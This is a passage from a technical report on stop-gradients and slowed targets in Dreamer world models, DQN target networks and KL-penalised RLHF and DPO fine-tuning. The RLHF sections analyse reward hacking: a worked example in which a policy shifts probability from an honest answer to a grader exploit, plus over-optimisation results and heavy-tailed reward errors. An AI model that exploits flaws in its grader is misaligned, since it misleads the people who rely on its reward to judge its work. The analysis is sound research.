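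Suppose one variable records whether a door is open. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 before seeing the image and infers 0.9 after seeing it, so the KL is 0.37 nats. If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of both probabilities directly, in very small steps, they meet at 0.78 under a plain KL. With a weight of 0.8 on the prediction's gradient and 0.2 on the inferred state's, they meet at 0.87. If the gradient to the inferred state is stopped completely, the prediction moves to 0.9. In the full model, the inferred state must also support a reconstruction of the image, which helps keep it near its original value.

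Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV2 with and without balancing on 55 Atari games, using 200 million frames per game. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a professional games tester. The median score was 1.64 with balancing and 0.84 without. A second measure compares each score with the human world record and caps it at 1, so that a few very high scores can't dominate the average. This average was 0.25 with balancing and 0.16 without. Scores were better with balancing on 44 games, worse on 6 and within 5 per cent on the other 5.

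That is strong evidence that balancing helps, but the experiment changes both the ratio between the two directions and the strength of the pull on the inferred state. A plain KL has a weight of 1 in both directions, so balancing makes that pull five times weaker. None of the ablations in the paper's table separates the two effects.

Later papers still use balancing, but not always with the same formula. *DiWA* (2025), which adapts robot policies inside a world model, calls balancing crucial for sharp and consistent imagined sequences. Its printed formula puts the 0.8 on the term that moves the inferred state. This is probably a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's explanation that balancing makes the prediction converge faster. Code that followed the printed formula would give four times as much weight to moving the inferred state, which is the better-informed side, as to moving the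 prediction.

### DreamerV3's new weights and its floor

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, aiming to use the same settings for every task. This was difficult because different tasks need different strengths of pull on the inferred state. A strong pull towards the prediction helps remove irrelevant detail from complex 3D scenes, but in simple games, where a single pixel can matter, it may erase that pixel.

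DreamerV3 gives each direction its own weight, so the two no longer add up to 1. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the early settings as 0.5 for training the prediction and 0.1 for training the inferred state. The version published in Nature, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), uses 1 and 0.1. The ratio of the two weights went from 4 in DreamerV2 to 5 and then 10 in DreamerV3.

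It also puts a floor under each term:

max(1, KL(sg(q)‖p)) and max(1, KL(q‖sg(p)))

When the KL is below 1 nat, both terms equal the constant 1 and their gradients are zero. This floor addresses a form of collapse in which the inferred state ignores the image. Such a state is easy to predict and brings the KL to zero, but it is useless for planning. With the floor, lowering the KL below 1 nat doesn't reduce the loss, so training then concentrates on reconstructing images and predicting rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that the floor applies to the KL summed over all the state's variables. A lone door variable with a KL of 0.37 nats would get no gradient from either term, but 32 variables like it would add up to about 12 nats and get the full gradient.

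With these changes, one configuration worked on more than 150 tasks. In an ablation on 14 of them, Hafner and colleagues found that balancing and the floor contributed more than any other technique they had added for robustness. They removed the two together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

### How far to slow the better-informed side

The Dreamer results support the rule of thumb that the side with more information should move less, though how much more information it has can vary. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) hides a changing part of the camera image from the encoder, so the inferred state contains less information. The paper still gives more than half the weight to training the prediction, so that the model learns how the scene changes.

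Both methods slow one side rather than stopping it completely, because the small remaining pull is useful. In the VQ-VAE it keeps the encoder's outputs near the codes. In Dreamer it makes the inferred states easier to predict, which allows DreamerV3 to predict each variable separately and so imagine sequences quickly. A complete stop would remove this regularisation, and the VQGAN runs without code replacement show how harmful that can be. The case for Dreamer relies more on argument, since DreamerV2's ablation table has no run with a complete stop on the inferred state.

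The encoder can also stop moving partway through training. *NSVQ* (2026), a method for training codebooks, lets the encoder and the codes adapt to each other until the average commitment loss has gone 10 epochs without a new low. It then freezes the encoder and fits the codebook to the encoder's fixed outputs.

Sometimes it is better to stop the gradient to the target completely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains language models to predict their own next hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes for the next word or word fragment. On a collection of short children's stories, letting the target move lowered the validation losses by about 0.02. But simple classifiers that predict later words from the hidden states did best with one stop-gradient on the target and another on the layer that turns hidden states into words. On an arithmetic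 puzzle and a path-finding task, the stop-gradient on the target was essential for high accuracy. These experiments compare a complete stop with none, so a weak pull like Dreamer's might do as well or better.

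## Target networks in deep Q-learning

Next-latent prediction stops the gradient to its target but recomputes the target from the live weights at every step. Deep Q-learning, which trains agents to choose actions, also stops the gradient, but it usually computes the target from an old copy of the weights. The old copy made DQN much better at Atari games. It also slows training, and it can't prevent every kind of divergence.

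### Q-values and the DQN loss

A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. An agent with correct Q-values only needs to pick the action with the highest one.

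Q-learning, in its original form, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it moves the entry for that step a little way towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. If the entry is 2, the reward 1, the best next entry 3 and γ = 0.9, the target is 3.7, and a step size of 0.1 raises the entry to 2.17.

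No table has room for every possible screen of a video game. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues built to play Atari games from the screen image, replaces the table with a neural network with weights θ. Its loss for one step of experience is

½(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, a copy of the Q-network refreshed every K steps. DQN also stores past steps of play in a replay memory and trains on random batches of them. Without this memory, a batch would consist of nearly identical consecutive frames.

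DQN needs such precautions because it combines function approximation (a network instead of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. This combination, known as the deadly triad, can make the estimates grow without limit. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, while the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. The replay memory also adds experience from older policies.

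### What the target network added to DQN

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with and without each of the two precautions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the game scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
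| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

The target network raised the score in all five games, with or without replay. Replay made a bigger difference than the target network in four of them. With replay, adding the target network raised the score by between 21 per cent (Enduro) and 82 per cent (River Raid) in four games, and multiplied it by 3.5 in Seaquest.

Scores don't show whether the Q-values were sound. In the blog post *Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Dudev, Hussain and colleagues checked this with a small replication on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. If no reward is larger than 1, no correct Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for their γ of 0.99. They counted a run as diverged if its estimates went above that limit. All 25 runs on each task diverged with neither precaution, and none diverged with a target network.

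The agents with only a target network still played poorly, and on the pole task they did worse than agents with neither a target network nor replay. The agents that balanced the pole best had replay but no target network, and they diverged the most. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, which it can do even when all its values are far too high. On the hardest task, though, no agent learned anything useful in a run that diverged.

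### A frozen target that still diverges

In the one-weight example from the start of the report, training updates only the first of two states, whose values are w and 2w, and the right answer is w = 0. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0.9·2w = 1.8w, so a semi-gradient step of size 0.1 changes w to

w + 0.1·(1.8w − w) = 1.08w

and w grows by 8 per cent per step.

A target network with weight v keeps the target at 1.8v between refreshes. If training continues until w reaches the target, each refresh multiplies the weight by 1.8. With K steps between refreshes, the factor is 1.8 − 0.8·0.9ᴷ, which is above 1 for every K.

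The target network slows the growth of w. After 1,000 steps, w has grown by a factor of about 10³³ without a target network and by a factor of 357 with one refreshed every 100 steps. A short training run with a target network could therefore look stable while slowly diverging.

Training on the second state as well would help. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the second state leads back to itself. An update there pulls 2w towards 1.8w, which shrinks w. At γ = 0.9, w grows if less than two thirds of the updates come from the second state and shrinks if more do. The threshold is the same with a fully fitted target network, since each refresh multiplies w by 1.8(1 + p)/(1 + 3p), where p is the second state's share of updates, and this equals 1 at p = 2/3. In this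 example, the mix of training data determines whether w converges or diverges, and the target network affects only the speed.

### The full gradient and its price

The other obvious remedy is to remove the stop-gradient. The loss is then ½(0.8w)², its derivative is 0.64w, and a step of size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.936. Researchers call this derivative the residual gradient because the gap between the two sides of the loss is called the residual. It is the gradient of an actual loss function, so descending it with small enough steps can't make w diverge.

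But the values that minimize that loss can be wrong. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B and 0 from C, and there is no discount. The correct values are 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for A. Semi-gradient updates reach these values because they move B and C only toward their own rewards, and A toward the average of the values of B and C.

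The residual gradient also moves the values of B and C towards A's, since a step from A to B adds (A − B)² to the loss. B ends up at 0.75, halfway between its reward and A's value, and C ends up at 0.25. The summed squared error per episode then averages 0.125, which is lower than the 0.25 for the right values.

The reason is that the average of a squared error has two parts:

average of (error²) = (average error)² + variance of the error

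When the values are correct, A's average error is zero, but the individual errors are +0.5 and −0.5. That spread comes from the environment, and changing A's value can't remove it. The residual gradient reduces the spread by moving the values of B and C closer together, away from their correct values. The semi-gradient avoids this distortion because it holds the values of B and C fixed when it updates A.

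Gradient descent on only the first part, (average error)², would have to multiply the average error by the average of its gradient. Using the same sampled next state to estimate both factors brings back the variance. The need for two independent next states from one visit to A to get an unbiased estimate is called the double-sampling problem. A resettable simulator can supply both, but an agent acting in the world sees only one. Gradient TD methods avoid the problem by training a second set of weights to predict the average error, which takes extra memory and computation.

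If each action has only one possible outcome, as in the one-weight example, the variance is zero and the residual gradient is unbiased, but it can still converge very slowly. Che and colleagues measured convergence rates on Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 on which semi-gradient TD diverges. At the settings they used, the error with a target network was multiplied by 1 − 0.0038 at each step, so it halved about every 180 steps. The halving time works out to about 36,000 steps for residual minimization and 150,000 for GTD2, a gradient TD method.

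### What the convergence theorems demand

A target network prevents divergence in Baird's counterexample, though not in the one-weight example. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) explains that the model in Baird's problem has enough weights to fit any set of values exactly. Each refresh therefore performs the same update as a table would, which shrinks the error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size.

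Adding a second weight, u, gives the two-state example the same property. The values are now w and 2w + u, the second state again leads back to itself, and training updates both states equally often. With plain semi-gradient steps of size 0.1, the two weights spiral outwards, growing by about 0.8 per cent per step. With a target network, and the online weights fully fitted to its targets between refreshes, both values can match their targets exactly. The second state's value therefore shrinks by 10 per cent at each refresh, and the first state's value follows it to zero.

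Che and colleagues prove a general version for over-parameterised linear models, which have more weights than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. Neither the extra weights nor the target network is enough alone. Training diverges on Baird's problem with extra weights but no target network, and it fails in the one-weight example, which has a target network but no extra weights. Refreshes must also be far enough apart for the model to fit each set of targets well. In the two-weight example, their formula gives about 380 steps as a sufficient interval between refreshes.

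The model must also not amplify errors when it extrapolates values to next states it never trains on. The one-weight example breaks this condition because it doubles the first state's value to get the second's. Complete episodes meet the condition because the model also trains on every next state. If another policy collected the episodes, training must also reweight each step by how likely the trained policy is to take the next action. In a test on a small maze, training diverged with plain reweighting but not when the weights were normalised to sum to 1.

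Even then, the limit may be inaccurate. With full coverage of states and actions, its worst error is at most 2/(1 − γ) times that of the best fit the model could achieve, or 200 times at γ = 0.99.

For models with fewer weights, *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence with linear features and off-policy data. The proof requires small features, which rescaling can achieve, and a ridge penalty that pulls the trained weights towards zero. The learning rates must decay, with the target network's rate falling faster, so that it moves ever more slowly relative to the trained weights. The proof also requires two limits on the size of the weights, which keep the target from changing abruptly but should rarely take effect in practice.

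The ridge penalty is much of the reason training converges, but it also changes the solution. In the one-weight example, a penalty of ½ηw² changes the factor per refresh from 1.8 to 1.8/(1 + η), so training converges once η is above 0.8. With zero rewards, it converges to the right answer. But suppose the reward is −0.8 in the first state and 0.2 at every later step. The correct values are then 1 and 2, so w should be 1. With η = 1, training settles where 2w = −0.8 + 1.8w, at w = −4, which is further from the correct weight than zero is. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same weakness in regularised solutions. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error, but it grows quickly when the data rarely cover some states.

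The 2022 paper adds truncation, which clips the estimates to the range that correct values could occupy. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.9, the top of that range is 10. In the one-weight example, the target could then never exceed 9, so w would stay bounded but stop at 9, still far from zero.

Neural networks are harder to analyse because their response to an update changes as they learn. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a condition much like that of Settai and colleagues. If training fits each target completely, it converges when the pull towards the target is stronger than the target's response. In the one-weight example the pull is 1 and the response is 1.8, so the condition is not met.

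They also show that periodic refreshes don't make an unstable problem stable if the step size decays to zero. With tiny steps, the network barely moves between refreshes, so K steps towards an old target are almost the same as K steps towards a live one. Refreshes help when the step size stays above some minimum, as it often does in practice. They prove convergence in this case, even with non-linear networks and off-policy data, provided that the refresh period is well tuned and the update includes suitable regularisation. The regularisation matters because no refresh period alone would make the one-weight example converge.

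When a target network makes training converge, it changes how training reaches the solution but not the solution itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about a related method that infers people's preferences from their choices. With a linear model and on-policy data, training ends at the same approximation as plain TD learning. Any bias from the model or the data remains.

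### The cost of delay

Old targets slow learning down. If the agent discovers a reward ten steps ahead, its effect on value estimates can move back by only one state per refresh, because the target network doesn't change in between. Even if the network fits its targets perfectly before each refresh, the largest error is only guaranteed to shrink to γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.99 and a refresh every K = 1,000 steps, halving that error could take 69 refreshes, or 69,000 steps.

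Refreshing the target network more often makes each fit less accurate. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, using a small grid world and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Agents with short refresh periods sometimes failed completely. Those with medium periods learned quickly but then stopped improving, while those with long periods learned slowly and succeeded.

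They attribute the shortest update period's failure on the grid world to overestimation. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the larger estimate averages 0.5. The maximum in the target therefore turns noise into a systematic error, which bootstrapping passes on to earlier states. Holding the target network fixed lets each Q-value average over many noisy samples before it enters the next maximum.

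How often to refresh the target network depends on how far training has come. Early on, the estimates are so wrong that even a rough fit improves them, but near the end a rough fit adds more error than the refresh removes. Weissmann and colleagues prove for Q-learning with a table that a constant period between refreshes wastes samples and that the period should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n counts the refreshes. At γ = 0.99 it would double about every 103 refreshes. In their experiments, growing periods fixed runs that started with too short a period and didn't harm those that started with a long one. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and their Lunar Lander runs used plain gradient descent instead of the more common Adam.

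On easy problems, delaying the target may not help. In *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020), Q-learning with a neural network performed well on a set of control tasks without a target network, and adding one that refreshed every 4, 64 or 256 updates made it worse. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for robots that learn from each observation once and then discard it. A target network made their method perform worse unless it followed the trained network very closely. Their agent stays stable by normalising its inputs and internal activations and by rescaling its errors. It also learns on-policy, which removes one part of the deadly triad.

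### Learning without a target network

Normalisation helps because it limits how much larger one state's features can be than another's. If both features in the one-weight example were normalised to 1, the target would be 0.9w instead of 1.8w, and a semi-gradient step would shrink w by 1 per cent. The two states would then have the same value, but a real network has many features and can still give states different values when their feature vectors point in different directions.

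*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that TD learning with layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights converges without a target network or a replay memory, even with off-policy data and a non-linear network. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for each input separately. The paper's algorithm, PQN, replaces the replay memory with many copies of the game running in parallel, so that each batch still contains varied experience.

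PQN converges on Baird's counterexample, where the version without regularisation fails. On Atari it is competitive with Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and can train up to 50 times faster than DQN. Much of that speed presumably comes from running the games and the network together on one graphics processor, which a large replay memory makes impractical. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what removing the target network contributes on its own.

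Another option is to use live targets but penalise the network for changing its outputs too quickly. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022) treats a target network as an implicit regulariser and replaces it with an explicit one:

½(sg(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′; θ)) − Q(s, a; θ))² + ½κ(Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻))²

The lagging copy θ⁻ no longer supplies the target, so information about a reward can start to spread at once. θ⁻ only anchors the network's current estimates, with a strength κ that the programmer can set separately from the refresh period. The paper reports that this method learns from fewer samples than a standard target network.

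Training can diverge with this method too. In the one-weight example with κ = 4, w settles between refreshes at 1.25 times its anchored value, so it grows by a quarter with each refresh. If κ is below 0.8, w diverges even between refreshes. The method still needs a second copy of the network. Its penalty for moving away from an older copy resembles the one that keeps a language model near its reference model during fine-tuning.

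Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, in *Bridging the Performance-Gap Between Target-Free and Target-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), save most of the memory a target network needs by keeping an old copy of only the last layer. This copy computes the target from the output of the live network's earlier layers, so every update to those layers still changes the target a little.

To make up for the delay, iS-QL gives the network several last layers, or heads. Head 1 learns from targets computed by the frozen head, head 2 learns from targets computed by head 1, and so on. At each refresh, every head's weights move one place down the chain. A network with nine trained heads works on nine successive Bellman updates at once, while DQN works on one.

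They compared learning speed, measured as the average score over the whole of training, on 15 Atari games with five runs each:

| Network | Held part | Learning speed relative to a full target network |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | nothing | 60% lower |
| Original DQN | last layer, 3 trained heads | 15% lower |
| DQN with layer normalisation | nothing | 10% lower |
| DQN with layer normalisation | last layer, 9 trained heads | 6% higher |

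These runs isolate the effect of the target network better than the PQN comparison. Layer normalisation removed most of the need for a held copy, and adding the chain of heads removed the rest, using about half as many weights as a full target network requires. Increasing the number of heads to 49 slightly reduced performance, perhaps because the shared layers couldn't support so many different estimates.

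Full target networks still perform better in several settings. Without layer normalisation, none of the alternatives in the table matched one. In a larger network with layer normalisation, removing the target network altogether still reduced performance by 8 per cent on 10 games. Vincent and colleagues also cite two studies of large Q-networks in which the target network was crucial to the gains from size. They cite two other methods that were designed to work without a target network and that later researchers improved by adding one.

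## The frozen reference model in RL fine-tuning

When reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tunes a language model, the policy starts as an exact copy of a reference model. Training for reward moves the policy away from the reference, and a penalty grows with the distance between them. In the standard set-up nothing updates the reference, so the penalty always measures the distance from the model that training started with. A target network, by contrast, has to change during training because it supplies the values that a Q-network is trained to match.

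The reward often comes from a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training then adjusts the policy to score well with the reward model. But the reward model was trained mostly on responses like the reference model's, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give this as one reason for the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied, and in their writing tasks it had to keep the text coherent, because they asked people to judge only the style.

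### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) the reference's, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where E averages over the policy's responses and the KL is the reverse one, which training code estimates from samples. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) already used an objective of this form to keep a fine-tuned sequence model near the original.

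The optimum has a closed form. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalised.

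Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret KL-penalized fine-tuning as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if it was odd.

A real run may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues computed the optimal reward for a small model and found that PPO, a standard RL algorithm, was still significantly below it after two million responses. Longer training closed most of the gap.

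### An honest answer and an exploit

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.99, which earns a reward of 0.5, and a response that exploits a flaw in the grader with probability 0.01, which earns 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of the exploit by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 2.7, and the probability of the exploit rises to 0.027. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, and the probability rises to 0.60.

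The outcome also depends heavily on how often the reference already shows the exploit:

| Exploit's probability under the reference | Cost of making it certain | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 nats | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The second column follows from the probability p of an event under the reference. Among policies that always produce the event, the one with the lowest KL from the reference multiplies the probability of every response in the event by 1/p and sets all others to zero. Its KL is ln(1/p), so the penalty discourages behavior the reference almost never produces but has little effect on behavior it sometimes produces.

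The KL here covers the whole response, however long it is. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, they let the KL reach 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens (words or word fragments). A KL of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always write something that the reference would write once in 22,000 attempts.

The penalty is calculated the same way whether the rare response is an exploit or a better proof. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, point out that developers often use a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, as the reference. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviours, and the penalty then makes the wanted ones hard to recover. In experiments with the SmolLM2 family of small language models, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards than the reverse order. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud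 (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found a similar problem in an arithmetic task where a few critical tokens largely decided the result. Relaxing the penalty on those tokens made training more efficient.

### DPO: the same reference in a supervised loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of responses that people have already compared. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It uses the optimum backwards: if the policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. When two responses answer the same prompt, Z cancels from the difference between their rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, turns this difference into the probability that people prefer one response. The loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is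 therefore

−log σ(β·[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The reference probabilities are constants for each pair. They make the loss measure how much more the policy favours w than the reference did, so a policy can still prefer l and make progress.

When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and σ gives every pair a weight of 0.5. This holds even when the reference rarely produces the preferred response, the case in which Cha and Cho argue that the loss gives almost no gradient. The weight falls only as the policy moves. If the reference gives w and l probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the bracket has grown to 4.6 by the time the policy gives them equal probability. The weight is then 0.39 at β = 0.1, but 0.01 at β = 1. A rare preferred response is therefore hard to learn mainly when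 β is large.

### What the penalty preserves

Early work on fine-tuning with rewards repeatedly encountered language drift, in which a model's messages stop being normal language because the reward doesn't require them to be. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a model trained for positive sentiment without the penalty wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". With the penalty, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for vivid description.

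*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) shows the same contrast in agents that describe pictures to each other. Without a KL term, one caption read "it is camping camping" and continued in that way. With the term, the caption became "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical, although "on" is wrong.

As this caption suggests, text can be fluent and still lose its meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied a translation game whose only reward was for successful communication. Adding a reward for text that a language model finds likely kept the syntax more normal, but it didn't preserve the meaning and made the agents overuse common grammatical words. That reward is only one of the two terms in a KL penalty. The missing term keeps responses varied, so a full penalty might have done better on word frequencies. Tying the messages to images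 worked best.

An accident at OpenAI showed even more clearly that the penalty can keep text from turning into gibberish without correcting the goal. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

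### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The best-measured comparison with unanchored training comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory, and they can hardly win without cooperating. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through moves. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human shares.

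*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) first used a penalty for departing from a human-like policy in the search that an agent runs before each move. The human-like policy came from imitating recorded games. With the right penalty, the search predicted human moves as accurately as that policy did and scored much higher.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the penalty throughout self-play and kept the imitation policy fixed throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits. During search, it draws a random penalty weight for each player, between 0.0001 and 0.1 on most turns. It chooses its own move using the smallest weight, so it plays mostly to win while modeling the other players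 as fairly human.

Two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent against a varied population of other agents, where an equal share would be about 14 per cent. DORA, which learned by self-play from random weights, scored 13 per cent. DNVI, which started self-play from the human imitation policy but had no penalty for moving away from it, scored 15 per cent. A version of DNVI that limited drift by keeping its newly learned policy out of the self-play games scored 20 per cent. Starting from the human imitation policy was therefore not enough to keep the benefits of human play.

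These agents also used different search methods, which could explain part of the gap. In a further test, Bakhtin and colleagues gave all of them the same search. As training went on, DORA and DNVI got worse at predicting moves in held-out human games. The more strongly anchored Diplodocus stayed accurate while its score against human-like agents rose.

The result also held in games with human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, the two Diplodocus agents had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each, while DORA averaged 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus beats the best humans.

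Anchoring works well here partly because the reward is the true score of the game, so the human policy only has to supply conventions. In RLHF the reference also has to protect against errors in the reward, which is harder.

### Over-optimisation and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well it does this. They let a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. It labelled comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold reward in the RL runs followed

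d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run followed the same gold-reward curve as an unpenalised one but settled at an earlier point, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits each update's distance from a recent policy, so even their unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

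*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this as a practical objection to the Bayesian account. If explicit penalties do little more than early stopping does, fine-tuning may not approximate the Bayesian update the theory describes.

DPO-type methods also over-optimise, even though their loss includes the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed this using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for the trained models' tendency to write longer answers didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

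The 2022 experiments left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then with a KL budget of K and M comparisons, the best possible gain is roughly

σ·√(2·min(K, log M))

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's responses by exp(r/β). If their rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this raises the mean reward by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence from the reference of K = σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ·√(2K). M reflects how many responses the data can distinguish. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference selects for errors in the reward model. Doubling the data therefore supports only about 0.7 nats of extra movement.

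They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-weight gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, while a linear fit in M explained 57 per cent. Plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well as the square root, but the square root was the better fit for the two larger proxies. They saw the same pattern when they reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by exp(r/β), which approximates the exact optimum. The limit is therefore not specific to PPO, although they haven't yet tested it by training policies.

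Whether to keep the penalty now depends on the task. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, cite several projects that did better without it, and say that the penalty has been of most interest where a program can't check the answers and the reward is easier to exploit. A small β also worked better in their own mathematics experiments. But some of those runs pulled the policy towards a sharpened version of the original model, which was unstable as a target on its own, so they are weaker evidence about an ordinary reference.

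In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by contrast, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that value, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing one response over another by e^10,000 if its reward is higher by 1, so the penalty barely changes the optimum. It presumably helped by making training more stable along the way.

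### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

Random errors in the reward do not necessarily lower true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy still raises the gold reward. Part of the proxy's increase comes from noise, and that share depends on how much of the proxy's variance is noise. The decline in their experiments must therefore have another cause, such as errors that are not normally distributed or that depend on the response's quality.

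*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the KL penalty works can depend on how the errors in the proxy reward are distributed. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and almost no gain in quality.

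Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 if it produces rewards above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its responses and otherwise behaves like the reference. The reference produces such rewards once in a million responses, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats. The policy can also get the same increase by producing rewards above a million in one response out of 100,000, with a KL of only 0.00015 nats. If the reward errors instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the first approach would require a KL of about 5,000 nats.

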